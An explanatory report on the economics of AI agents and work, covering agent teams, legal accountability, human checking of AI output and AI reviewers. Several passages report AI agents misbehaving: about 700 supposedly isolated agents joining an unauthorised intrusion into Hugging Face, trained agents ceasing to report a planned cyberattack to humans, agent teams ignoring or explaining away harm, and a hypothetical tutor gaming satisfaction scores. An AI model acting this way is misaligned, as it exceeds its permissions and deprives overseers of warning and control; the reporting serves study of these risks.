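Some groups of agents are already much larger. Zarov and colleagues report that about 10,000 agents worked at the same time in the group that produced OpenAI's final proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. But according to *Organizing Intelligence*, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown attributes less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents. He gives most of the credit to single agents that can work on a problem for a long time.

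Mathematics also suits large groups of agents because a proof is either right or wrong, whereas a commercial product has to meet many requirements at once. Lin, in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, describes an experiment at the coding company Cursor in which a large group of agents built a web browser from scratch, but the browser fell far short of polished software.

### Problems that nobody owns

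A team can also do every assigned task and still fail because of a problem that nobody was assigned to prevent. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, each made up of a project manager and eight programmers running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Meeting both goals was impossible, so the test measured which one the agents would sacrifice.

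With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than single agents' programs did. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and only one and five points with two weaker models. But on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. We therefore can't assume that more capable models will make safer or more dangerous teams, or predict a team's behavior by testing one agent.

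Much of the gap in the sepsis task came from what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer worked on one part, and often nobody tested the whole program on real data. Agents that noticed a problem outside their part were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to someone else. Single agents scored 24 points higher on average across the five models, but the difference fell to four points after Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. In the news task, this explanation held up consistently for only one model.

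Group chats and reviews by other agents did not reliably help. The best remedy was to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with the power to change anyone's work, and to have the project manager write down the safety requirements at the start. With these changes, teams matched single agents on the sepsis task. They also did so on the news task with every model except Opus 4.6, for which the changes closed only part of the gap.

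Human firms solve the same problem by putting someone in charge of safety. In the study, the safety lead was another AI agent, so the failure didn't create a job for a person. People would keep that job only if they did it better than agents, which the study didn't test. All the models came from one company, so others may behave differently.

A firm might not want to fix a program that misses sepsis cases, because a program that misses more cases also tends to spend less on treatment. An owner who looked only at costs could mistake the failure for good management, unless someone made the firm pay for the harm.

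Owners may also hear less about problems from agents that have trained together. In one of Zarov and colleagues' tests, other agents pressed the trained agents to join a cyberattack. They refused throughout training, but the share of runs in which one of them reported the plan to the humans in charge fell from 77% to zero. This may be because training never rewarded agents for reporting to outsiders, though the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

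### Businesses run by agents

Running a business is harder than finishing a project, because early mistakes can affect everything that follows. In 2025 Anthropic had its Claude model run a small shop in an experiment called Project Vend. *Organizing Intelligence* reports that in this and similar trials, AI-run stores performed worse over long periods unless they had a lot of supporting tools and procedures.

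More recent evidence comes from simulations. YC-Bench simulates running a business and scores agents by their final cash. Zarov and colleagues' trained model finished with $1.25 million alone and $1.44 million with up to eight hires, but did worse with up to two or four hires than alone. Two other models never reached $0.5 million, with or without hires, so the choice of model mattered more than the size of the team. In KellyBench, which tests betting, the trained model lost about 4% of its money alone and 23% with up to eight hires.

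Simulations leave out much of what makes a real business difficult, such as lawsuits and customers who change their minds. They are evidence that AI agents can make a long series of business decisions, but not that agents could run an ordinary company unattended.

An incident in July 2026 suggests that getting agents to coordinate may be easier than getting them to work together towards what a firm's owners want. *Organizing Intelligence* recounts that during tests of cybersecurity skills, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate and exchanged 70,000 messages. About 700 of them then took part in an unauthorised intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No one had organised them, and they shared false beliefs about how the test would grade them.

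### People as managers of agents

If agents can't yet run firms alone, people could manage them. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, expect workers to spend more of their time dividing tasks and money among agents, checking results and keeping the agents working toward the team's goals. This fits the model, in which coordinators become more valuable than coders and writers when AI is highly skilled but poor at coordinating.

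Software can take over some of this management too. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe an experiment in which an AI agent had to divide a budget among the stages of a project. A limited budget hurt the project's quality less when the agent only estimated how much each stage would gain from more money and a conventional algorithm divided the budget. The advantage grew as budgets got tighter and projects got harder. Better software therefore helped make up for the agent's weakness at dividing a budget, without a human manager.

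Early evidence from new companies is mixed. Start-ups built around AI employ 25% fewer people than others founded at the same time, and managers make up a smaller share of their staff, according to research cited in *Organizing Intelligence*. But some of their other employees may direct agents without the title of manager.

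## Does the need for someone to be accountable keep people in production?

Even if AI agents could run a firm on their own, somebody would have to answer for what they did. This need keeps some people in work today, because the law in fields such as medicine requires a licensed person to approve certain decisions. But a company with enough money or insurance can often answer for an AI's mistakes at least as well as the worker the AI replaced, and some regulators have begun to accept this. Accountability will probably protect the jobs of a few senior people for a long time, and those of other workers only until the rules change.

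### The case for a human signature

Nobody can jail an AI system, strike it off a professional register or shame it, and under current law nobody can sue it. A doctor who carelessly prescribes the wrong drug can lose her licence, which gives patients a reason to trust her prescriptions. An AI system that chose the drug would face no such penalty, so it seems a person must still sign the prescription.

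Many people who work with AI share this intuition. One interviewee in *No One to Blame* (2026) said that "we cannot put an algorithm to jail". Another, an AI strategy adviser, doubted that it made sense to punish a machine that nobody could rehabilitate. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) makes it a principle that responsibility must always stay with people, such as developers, operators or decision-makers.

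Requiring someone to be accountable protects jobs less than it sounds. One developer can answer for a system that makes millions of decisions, so the requirement could be met everywhere while almost nobody had work. How many people it protects depends on what accountability is supposed to achieve.

### Compensation, deterrence, punishment and explanation

Compensating a victim doesn't require a human being, because a solvent company or an insurer can pay whether a person or a machine made the mistake. If a wrong prescription does $500,000 of harm, few doctors could pay from their savings, which is one reason they carry malpractice insurance.

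Holding a person responsible for an AI agent gives them a reason to prevent harm, but *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that this deters nothing if they had no practicable way to stop it. It is often better to hold the company that runs the agent responsible. Suppose a $200,000 safety test would prevent $1 million of harm. A company that has to pay for the harm saves $800,000 by running the test. But if the company owns only $100,000, it can't lose more than that, so skipping the test is cheaper. Deterrence therefore needs a company with enough to lose, an insurer that requires the test, or managers who fear prison.

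The need to punish someone is the strongest reason to keep a human accountable, because only people can go to prison and an AI may not experience a fine as a loss. But punishment is fair only if the person did something wrong, and that person is usually an executive who ignored warnings rather than an employee who approved one of a thousand routine cases. A large firm may therefore need only a few people who could fairly be punished.

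Explanation is the fourth role. In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) defines an agent as accountable to a forum, such as a court, if the forum can ask for information about the agent's actions, discuss that information with the agent and impose a sanction. He thinks too much of today's AI doesn't meet any of these conditions. The first two problems seem fixable, since software can record every step it takes and answer questions about it at any hour. Whether the answers are true is a separate problem, which also arises when people explain their own decisions.

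So a human is clearly necessary only for some kinds of punishment, and that person can head the company instead of working on each task.

### How a human requirement affects wages

If every task did need a person, the effect on wages would be large. In *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, a National Bureau of Economic Research chapter, Garicano (2025) compares autonomous AI, which can attempt a problem without a person, with non-autonomous AI, which needs a person to supply judgment, accountability or physical work for each problem.

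Suppose AI can solve 80 of every 100 accounting problems. A junior accountant can solve 60, and a senior accountant can solve 90, including all 80 that AI can solve. Suppose also that there is more compute than there are problems to use it on, so some of it sits idle and its price falls to zero.

If the AI is autonomous, the junior loses her job because the AI does it better at no cost. The senior keeps some work, solving 10 of the 20 problems that the AI can't solve, but has less to do each time the AI improves. Most of the income goes to whoever controls the supply of problems, such as a firm with loyal clients.

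If the AI is not autonomous, human time becomes the scarce input and all the income goes to labour. The junior can now solve 80 problems with AI's help, while the senior still solves 90. The senior's lead falls from 50% to 12.5%, so their pay moves closer together and both stay employed. Ide and Talamàs (2023), whose model Garicano builds on, likewise found in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* that autonomous AI favours the most knowledgeable people and non-autonomous AI the least knowledgeable.

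Garicano's prediction of full employment assumes that people's time limits how many problems the economy can solve. Signing may take too little time for this assumption to hold. Suppose there are 2 million tax returns a year and 1,000 accountants who each work 1,800 hours. If each return takes an accountant an hour, they can finish only 1.8 million, so every accountant is valuable. If AI prepares the returns and a signature takes one minute, about 19 accountants can sign them all. The law still requires a person to sign every return, but the other 981 accountants have to find different work.

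A rule that requires an hour of human time would protect all 1,000, but 200,000 returns would go unfinished even though AI could prepare them. As AI improves, customers lose more from such a rule and have more reason to campaign against it.

Expensive legal procedures could also harm workers who don't sign anything. In Garicano's model, somebody has to turn a messy need into a task that AI can attempt. This work includes checking the result and making it safe to pay for, and Garicano counts liability rules among the things that raise or lower its cost. Suppose an autonomous AI's attempt at a task is worth 80 cents on average. If the work costs 50 cents per task, entrepreneurs create new tasks until compute is scarce again and earns 30 cents per attempt. People can then earn wages by saving compute. If the work costs 90 cents, entrepreneurs create no new tasks and less knowledgeable workers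 lose their jobs.

### Driverless cars

A taxi driver who causes a crash can face a lawsuit, the loss of her licence or prison. A driverless taxi has no driver to hold accountable, so the company that runs it is accountable instead. Waymo, the best-known example, operates in 15 American metropolitan areas. Fortune reported in November 2026 that its cars were giving more than half a million rides a week.

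That month, California showed how a regulator can hold such a company to account. Three Waymo cars had driven into an active construction closure on a freeway, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's cars from freeways, effective 11 November. Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

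The order covered only California, but Waymo suspended freeway rides in all its markets. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) notes that this was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted its freeway rides in the state. Waymo also issued two federal safety recalls. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) links them to closed freeway lanes and to places where people direct traffic by hand.

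In one respect, a company is easier to sanction than a driver. Taking away a taxi driver's licence removes one dangerous driver from the road, while California's order applied to every Waymo car in the state, including those that had not yet reached a construction zone but might have made the same mistake. It is less clear how well the threat of such orders deters a company. The department acted because Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier restrictions and corrective measures.

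The ban also gave human drivers some freeway trips back. But California imposed it because the software made mistakes, not because passengers needed somebody to punish. If Waymo fixes the mistakes, accountability will not require a person behind the wheel.

### AI prescriptions in Utah

Medicine has stricter rules. American law allows only licensed professionals to prescribe drugs (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, Associated Press). But a Utah programme can waive such rules for AI companies, and in January 2026 it let Doctronic launch a chatbot that renews prescriptions.

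The chatbot confirms the patient's identity and existing prescription, then asks about side effects, new illnesses and other drugs. It can send a renewal to a pharmacy or pass a difficult case to a doctor. A renewal costs the patient $4, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

Doctors do less at each stage of the pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires a doctor to approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision after it is made. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. The state later made the first stage stricter by applying it to the first 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs. In July 2026, Doctronic still expected to move to full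 automation soon.

The number of jobs depends more on these percentages than on whether a doctor is named. Suppose patients request a million renewals a year and each review takes three minutes. Reviewing them all would take 50,000 hours, or about 28 doctors working 1,800 hours each. Reviewing 10% would take about three doctors, and reviewing 5% would take one or two. If a doctor's time costs $150 an hour, each review costs $7.50, nearly twice what Doctronic charges, so the company has a reason to want fewer reviews.

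Every renewal still goes out under a doctor's licence, but the agreement moves much of the responsibility to Doctronic. The Utah office's *Frequently Asked Questions* cites the licence as proof that "there is an accountable practitioner behind every order" and adds that the licensing standards for these doctors remain the same. However, the agreement changes how the state enforces some of them. The licensing division promised not to act against a doctor who is only the named prescriber for a renewal and has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. Doctronic is "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the system, and patients keep their right to sue.

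Doctors had little power to prevent this. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in an April letter that it had learned of the agreement only after the fact. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's reply, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). They wanted the state to halt the pilot. Alan Smith, the board's chair, told the Associated Press that the list of renewable drugs included blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. He described the state's message to the board as "no, you don't have a say in it".

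The pilot continued, and the state now consults a working group from the board on new proposals. The office's spring status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefits. According to early data from the State of Utah, doctors agreed with the AI's recommendations as often as they agreed with each other. This is encouraging, but doctors were still authorising every renewal, so it is only weak evidence of how safe the system would be without them.

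In October, Utah approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). In one, which goes beyond renewals, an AI system from Nolla Health will write first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of doctors' review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, and legislators in Iowa and Idaho have proposed licensing AI medical services outright.

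These pilots all cover fairly safe treatments. Utah has so far excluded controlled drugs, emergency care and unstable patients, and the office requires more evidence when a mistake would be more harmful or harder to undo. Human approval will therefore probably last longest in work such as surgery and intensive care, where one mistake can kill a patient.

### Insurance

Utah also requires companies in its pilots to hold malpractice insurance that explicitly covers AI, or to set aside money to insure themselves, before they enrol any patients. If insurers will cover AI's mistakes, the doctor's name is no longer needed to ensure that victims can be paid.

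An insurer might still insist on human review, but only where review saves more than it costs. Suppose mistakes cost an average of 50 cents per renewal without a doctor's review and 20 cents with it. A $7.50 review would then save only 30 cents. For a riskier treatment with average losses of $100 per patient, a review that halved those losses would save $50 and easily pay for itself. When insurance covers the losses, people keep the work because they catch mistakes rather than because someone can blame them, and they lose it if AI catches mistakes better.

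Rare disasters are harder to insure than frequent, unrelated mistakes. If a thousand doctors make mistakes independently, the total is fairly predictable from year to year. If one AI system replaces them all, a single flaw could harm patients across the country in the same week. Insurers may therefore limit their cover or charge a lot for it, which would slow automation. They could also require someone to watch for unusual patterns, but a small team could do that for the whole system.

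### Blame without control

A company may also keep a person in the process mainly to take the blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, a worker with little control over an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure and so protect the company and its technology.

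A doctor who signs 1,000 AI-generated prescriptions in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each. If a proper review takes three minutes, she can review only 160. When a patient is harmed, her name is on the prescription, although she had no realistic chance of spotting the problem. Disciplining her would do little to prevent the next mistake, because the company decides how many prescriptions she must sign.

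*No One to Blame* describes a wider pattern in which accountability shifts away from those responsible. The blame can fall on AI as well as on people. If a chatbot seems human, users may blame it rather than the company that deployed it.

Utah's promise not to discipline doctors merely for being named prescribers partly protects them from becoming scapegoats. But a doctor's signature gives patients little assurance if she risks little by signing. Giving her enough time to examine each case and the authority to refuse would solve this problem, but it is expensive enough to remove much of the saving from automation. Companies will therefore often prefer a quick signature unless the law or an insurer requires more.

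A doctor who can refuse to approve a treatment has some control over what her employer does, which gives her some bargaining power. If she only signs whatever appears on the screen, she still has a job, but the company can replace her with anyone who holds the same licence.

### Making AI legally responsible

The argument for a human signature would weaken further if the law could hold AI itself responsible. *How to Count AIs* proposes "A-corps", human-owned limited-liability companies for AI agents. A victim could sue the A-corp, and its owners could lose their investment.

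Owners could put too little money into an A-corp to cover the harm it causes. If an A-corp holds $10,000 and causes $1 million of harm, its owners have gained from the risk while the victim bears most of the loss. The proposal's defenders answer that legal doctrines already let victims pursue the owners of limited companies in some circumstances, and they are open to making owners pay more. Lawmakers could also require insurance or a minimum amount of capital.

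*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) compares such arrangements with the *peculium* of Roman law, a fund that capped what an owner had to pay for a dependant's dealings. It also considers AI systems with no identifiable human owner. If these systems held property, they would have something to lose, so sanctions might deter them as they deter companies. Punishing them might also satisfy people's desire for justice after a harm.

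An AI agent could escape a sanction by copying itself and obtaining new credentials. People can't easily do this, because they have one body and a history that follows them. *A Pragmatic View* concludes that institutions would have to create similar obstacles for AI, for example by tying each agent to an identity it couldn't discard.

A moral objection, made in *No One to Blame*, is that accountability remains incomplete if its target can't understand or experience the consequences. This seems right about punishment, but it is a weak objection to using A-corps for compensation, because a victim can use the money whether or not the AI feels the loss.

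Giving AI legal personality could also let its developers avoid too much responsibility, which is why the principle that people must remain responsible has wide appeal. An A-corp with well-funded human owners would satisfy that principle without needing any human workers, so even a cautious version of legal personhood for AI would remove one reason to employ people.

### How many workers does accountability protect?

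Signature rules protect licensed workers most and can give them a great deal of power. If every doctor in Utah refused to sign prescriptions tomorrow, pharmacies would soon run out of valid ones, even if AI could write them all well. On the withdrawal test, the initial loss would be large, but how long it lasted would depend on how quickly the state could change the law. Doctronic's chatbot was renewing prescriptions without the medical board's approval about three months after the company and the state signed their agreement.

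The protection is therefore as strong as the political support for it. The Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes licensing for medical AI, attributes most of the resistance to health workers' fears for their incomes. Smith insists that the danger to patients is real. Both concerns could keep the rules in place for years, especially after a well-publicised death. But states can compete for AI companies by relaxing their rules, and patients who can't find a doctor may welcome the change.

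Even where the rules survive, they protect the person who signs more than the people who prepare the work. An accounting partner may keep her job because she has to sign the audit, while AI replaces the juniors who checked the invoices. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz expects AI to let doctors manage thousands more patients. If he is right, a health system could keep human approval for every patient and still employ far fewer doctors.

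Most workers have no such rule to protect them. Nobody needs a licence to write advertisements or answer customers' questions. A customer who sues over an employee's costly mistake usually sues the employer, and would still sue the employer if an AI had made the mistake instead.

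## Will checking AI's work remain a human job?

Even where the law doesn't require a person to sign off on AI's work, firms may need people to check it, because a wrong answer can look just like a right one. People will probably keep doing some of this for years, especially where mistakes take a long time to appear. But checking is unlikely to keep most people employed. Computers can already do some of it, a few experts can monitor a large amount of work by checking a sample, and firms often gain by shipping work that nobody has checked.

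### Two costs and four zones

Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu make the fullest case for human checking in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They give each task two costs. The cost of automating it is

c_A = H / (K · (A + P))

where H is the complexity of the task, K is compute, A is public knowledge and P is a firm's private data. Compute and knowledge keep growing, so this cost keeps falling. The cost of checking the result is

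c_H = w · t / S

where w is an expert's wage, t is the time it takes for a mistake to come to light and S is the expert's experience. Some programming errors show up in milliseconds, but a bad investment in a start-up may take years to fail. The whole wait counts as a cost, because somebody is responsible for the result until the truth is known.

Experience makes checking faster, since an expert can often predict how something will turn out, but it doesn't always make checking cheaper. If an expert with twice the experience checks work in half the time but charges three times as much per hour, checking costs 50% more.

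A firm automates a task when c_A is below the wage it would otherwise pay. It has a person check the result when c_H is below its verification budget, the most it would pay for a check. These two conditions divide work into four zones. The zone names below come from the paper, and the examples are illustrations.

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone: finding the cheapest flight that arrives by noon | Runaway risk zone: planning how someone should invest for retirement |
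| **Hard to automate** | Human artisan zone: unblocking a kitchen sink | Pure tacit zone: bringing up a child |

A traveller can check an AI's flight booking in seconds, but a saver may wait 30 years to find out whether its savings plan was any good. Catalini, Hui and Wu think the first popular AI products made short texts, pictures and small pieces of code because people could see almost at once whether they liked the result.

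The paper's "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. It can hide some of the risk because the two shares may cover different tasks. If both shares are 60%, the gap is zero. But if only 40% of tasks are in both groups, AI can cheaply do another 20% that people can't afford to check.

### When reviewers can't keep up

Suppose a firm's AI agents draft 200 contracts a week and its lawyers spend 15 minutes checking each one, or 50 hours in total. If the agents' output grows tenfold and the lawyers' hours stay the same, they can check only 10% of the 2,000 contracts at the same pace. To check all of them, they would have to spend only 90 seconds on each.

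The firm could hold back the other 1,800 contracts, but it may earn more by sending them out. Suppose each contract brings in $60 before the cost of checks and mistakes, 4% contain a serious mistake, and each mistake costs the firm $1,000. Mistakes then cost an average of $40 per unchecked contract, leaving the firm with $20. Sending out all 1,800 earns an extra $36,000 a week. The firm would hold them back only if a mistake cost it more than $1,500.

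The firm would still prefer to have a lawyer check the contracts. At $80 an hour, a 15-minute check costs $20 and saves $40 if the lawyer catches every mistake, so the firm would hire more lawyers if it could find them at that rate. But if a shortage pushed their pay above $160 an hour, the check would cost more than it saved, and contracts would move from the safe industrial zone to the runaway risk zone.

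Mistakes may also cost clients money. If each mistake costs the client another $1,500, an unchecked contract costs the client an average of $60 while earning the firm $20. The firm still gains by sending the contract out unless the law makes it pay for the client's loss.

Better AI can also end human checking. If only 1% of contracts contained a serious mistake, a check would save $10 on average and still cost $20, so the firm would stop checking. The change may come suddenly. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who decides whether to use AI and how carefully to check its output, and finds that a small change in the worker's or the AI's ability can lead the worker to stop checking and accept the output as it is.

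### Would people be missed?

Catalini, Hui and Wu use the harm from unchecked work to answer Restrepo, in whose model output keeps growing with compute whether or not people work. They subtract from the economy's resources an amount

X = (1 − a) · (1 − s) · L

where L is the amount of work AI agents do, s is the share of it that people can afford to check, and a measures how well the agents do what people want, from 0 to 1. If agents do 1,000 units of work, a is 0.9 and people can check 30%, the loss is 70 units.

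The loss would halve if people checked 65% of the AI's work instead of 30%, or if the AI's reliability (a) rose from 0.9 to 0.95, which might take no extra human work. The paper's claim that people "will indeed be missed" therefore depends on AI staying unreliable enough that people must check its work.

It is also a claim about what society would lose, which is different from what employers would pay to prevent. In the contract example, clients would be better off if lawyers checked everything, but the firm may not hire lawyers to do it.

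### Fewer juniors, fewer experts

If people only check AI's work, fewer of them may also learn to check it well. Garicano warns that firms without juniors may later lack experienced people. The same applies to checkers, because a young lawyer learns to spot a bad contract partly by drafting hundreds of them. Catalini, Hui and Wu call this problem the "missing junior loop".

In the simplest version of the model, practice adds to a profession's experience while a fixed percentage of it fades each year. Suppose 10% fades and practice replaces exactly that much. If AI then halves practice, experience eventually falls by half, which doubles the cost of checking if wages stay the same. After seven years, checking would already cost about a third more.

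The fall in employment among young workers in exposed jobs is consistent with this, though it may have other causes. Software teams could also lose code review as a source of training. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, explains that reviews used to keep up because senior engineers could read code faster than juniors could write it. The team learned how its whole system worked by reading one another's changes.

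Catalini's remedy is simulated practice. A trainee could work through hundreds of unusual cases with AI, much as a pilot practises engine failures in a simulator, and perhaps learn faster than in a junior job. But according to the paper, if a computer can simulate a task perfectly, AI can learn to do it too.

### Experts who train their replacements

The other threat is that checking AI's work produces data that can train AI to do the checking. If a senior lawyer strikes the same risky clause out of 50 drafts, the firm has 50 examples it can use to train its AI. Catalini, Hui and Wu call this the "codifier's curse". One expert can refuse to help, but the firm can usually pay another who knows the same things.

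In Farsight's interview *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, Catalini says this happens in legal due diligence, financial modelling and medical triage as well as in software. Experts can earn well from correcting AI until it has learned what they know.

The loss of juniors makes human checkers scarcer, while training AI on experts' corrections can reduce the need for them by teaching AI to judge work in addition to doing it. If AI learns enough, output will suffer less from the shortage of experts. Society fares worst if the experts retire before AI has learned to replace them. Both threats hurt workers, because the first closes the way into the profession and the second lowers the value of being in it.

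### Proofs and tests

Mathematics is the clearest case where checking need not stay expensive or be done by people. A proof checker is a program that tests whether every step of a proof follows from earlier ones under fixed rules. In 2026, these programs checked AI-written proofs of major open problems, so mathematicians could rely on a result without first working through the whole argument.

A person still has to make sure that the statement the computer checks is the one mathematicians care about, because a perfect proof of the wrong statement is useless. But reading the statement usually takes far less time than reading the proof. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that even with perfect automatic checking, people must still specify what they want, and that this work grows in proportion to the size of the project. That is a reason to expect some human work to remain, though specifying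 what is wanted is a different job from checking.

Catalini tells Farsight that software has the fastest feedback and the most automatic tests of any field. A programmer can write a test once and run it on every later version of a program at almost no cost. But a test covers only what somebody thought to measure. The paper describes a hypothetical tutoring program that earns high satisfaction scores by giving students the answers. The program would do well on the company's measures while the students learned less.

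An exam at the end of the year could reveal that failure, so the goal can be measured, but only slowly. Other goals may be impossible to measure. A company can count how many people a new policy affects, but no test can settle whether the policy is fair when people disagree about what fairness means. Catalini thinks three kinds of work can't be measured: frontier research, work that depends on social agreement (such as politics), and deciding what is worth doing.

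He is much less confident about other fields. He calls appeals to taste and judgment "mostly cope", because AI keeps turning text, speech and behaviour into data that a computer can score. He also expects machines to match human intuition about unfamiliar situations in less than a decade. So even in his view, much of the protection that checking offers is temporary.

### AI reviewers and shared blind spots

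A firm could also have one AI system check another. Catalini, Hui and Wu warn that this creates false confidence, because systems trained in similar ways make similar mistakes. They assume a large penalty for this in their model but don't estimate its size.

Experiments confirm that the problem is real. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten AI judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. A standard formula says that n judges are then worth about

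n / (1 + (n − 1) · r)

independent ones, where r is the correlation. For ten judges this gives about 3.5. Adding more helps little, because at that correlation even an unlimited number would be worth fewer than five. The errors of the most accurate models overlapped even more, including those of models from different companies.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that when nine leading models judged whether one statement follows from another, together they were worth about as much as two independent judges. The best model did at least as well as the whole panel.

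AI judges can also prefer AI's way of writing. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked literature reviews written by people above those written by AI. An AI judge scored the human writers at 310 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 2,490, on the kind of scale used to rank chess players. It agreed with the experts much more closely on the simpler question of whether a review covered the right papers.

These findings are a good reason not to treat agreement among AI systems as proof. But a firm has to compare AI reviewers with the human reviewers it can actually get. In the earlier example, the 2,000 contracts contain 80 serious mistakes. Lawyers who check 200 contracts at random will find about eight, leaving about 72. An AI reviewer that read every contract but missed half the mistakes would leave 40.

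AI reviewers are also cheap compared with people. *VEX-Bench* (2026) found that fact-checking an AI-written article could cost more than 100 times as much as writing it, even when an AI agent did the checking. With the cheapest models, an article cost about 0.1 cents to write and over 20 cents to check. This supports the idea that checking costs more than producing, but 20 cents would pay a person earning $30 an hour for only 24 seconds of work.

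People can catch some of the mistakes AI misses by checking a random sample of its work. If the same faulty clause appears in 1% of a firm's contracts, lawyers who read 200 at random have about an 87% chance of seeing it, and the firm can then correct it everywhere. That chance stays about the same as the firm produces more contracts, so a small team looking for repeated mistakes need not grow with output. The team would probably miss a flaw that appears in one contract in 10,000, so sampling is much less reassuring where a single mistake could be disastrous.

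### A company that doubled its output

Software offers the best evidence of what firms do when AI produces more than people can check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

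Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The increase was small at first and grew as developers used AI more. The typical pull request also became larger, so developers didn't raise the count by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

The company's total output roughly tripled, but the number of people reviewing it grew by only half. AI tools took over much of the reviewing.

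| Share of pull requests | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person reviewed it and left a comment | 39% | 21% |
| An AI tool reviewed it | 19% | 84% |

Despite this, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise, and developers did not seem to need more bug fixes in the two weeks after an AI-written change. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but caution that these measures miss hidden defects, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so others may not see such large gains.

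Two weeks of bug fixes is too little evidence to tell whether AI reviewers are good enough to replace much of the human checking or whether the company is building up problems that will take years to appear.

People did more checking in total, even though their share of it shrank. The number of pull requests tripled while the share with a human comment fell from 39% to 21%, so the number with a human comment rose by about two thirds. In this case, AI increased the demand for human reviewers, but by much less than it increased output.

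*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations working on AI and found that human review tended to fall as signs of automation rose. However, the difference in human review between AI-written and other changes disappeared when the analysis accounted for who contributed them.

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey in which 45% of engineers and their managers called review capacity the main bottleneck in delivering software. Yet 47% said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code the same agents had written. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey.

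The human part of the job is changing too. In a survey of developers for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% used AI to understand the changes they were reviewing or to guide their review, and 89% checked whether AI's comments on those changes were valid. Checking that a program suits its purpose may remain a human job longest, because it is harder to automate than checking that the code runs.

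### If the checkers stopped work

If every human reviewer stopped work tomorrow, many firms could keep producing for a while. A software company can usually change its own rules and release code that only AI has reviewed, unless the law requires a person to sign off. The losses would come later, as mistakes reached customers.

The longer AI's mistakes take to appear, the longer an employer can do without the people who would have caught them, which weakens those people's bargaining position. Society most needs human checkers for these slow-to-appear mistakes, because automatic tests are worst at finding them, but this may also be the work for which checkers have the least power to demand payment.

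## Will people keep paying for human work because they trust or prefer it?

People will probably keep paying for some human work after AI can do it better, because a concert or football audience pays partly to see humans perform. But people seem much less willing to pay extra for human work than they say they are. And if buyers value some work only because a human does it, the people doing that work would have little power over the rest of the economy, which could run without them.

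People may prefer a human worker for several reasons. A patient may expect better treatment from a human therapist. An employer may trust a manager to keep promises that no contract could spell out. A concertgoer may want a human pianist even if a machine plays just as well. If AI starts to give better treatment than the therapist does, she loses her advantage, but the manager and the pianist may keep theirs.

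### Trusting people to do better work

Fundraising depends on donors trusting whoever is asking, but AI raised more than professional canvassers in one experiment. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. After a text conversation, participants decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more, and those who had talked to AI gave 21.3 pence more.

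AI also beat elite debaters, including four world champions, at changing people's minds about British policies. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. Much of AI's advantage seems to have come from writing more, since its replies averaged 294 words and the debaters' averaged 54. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

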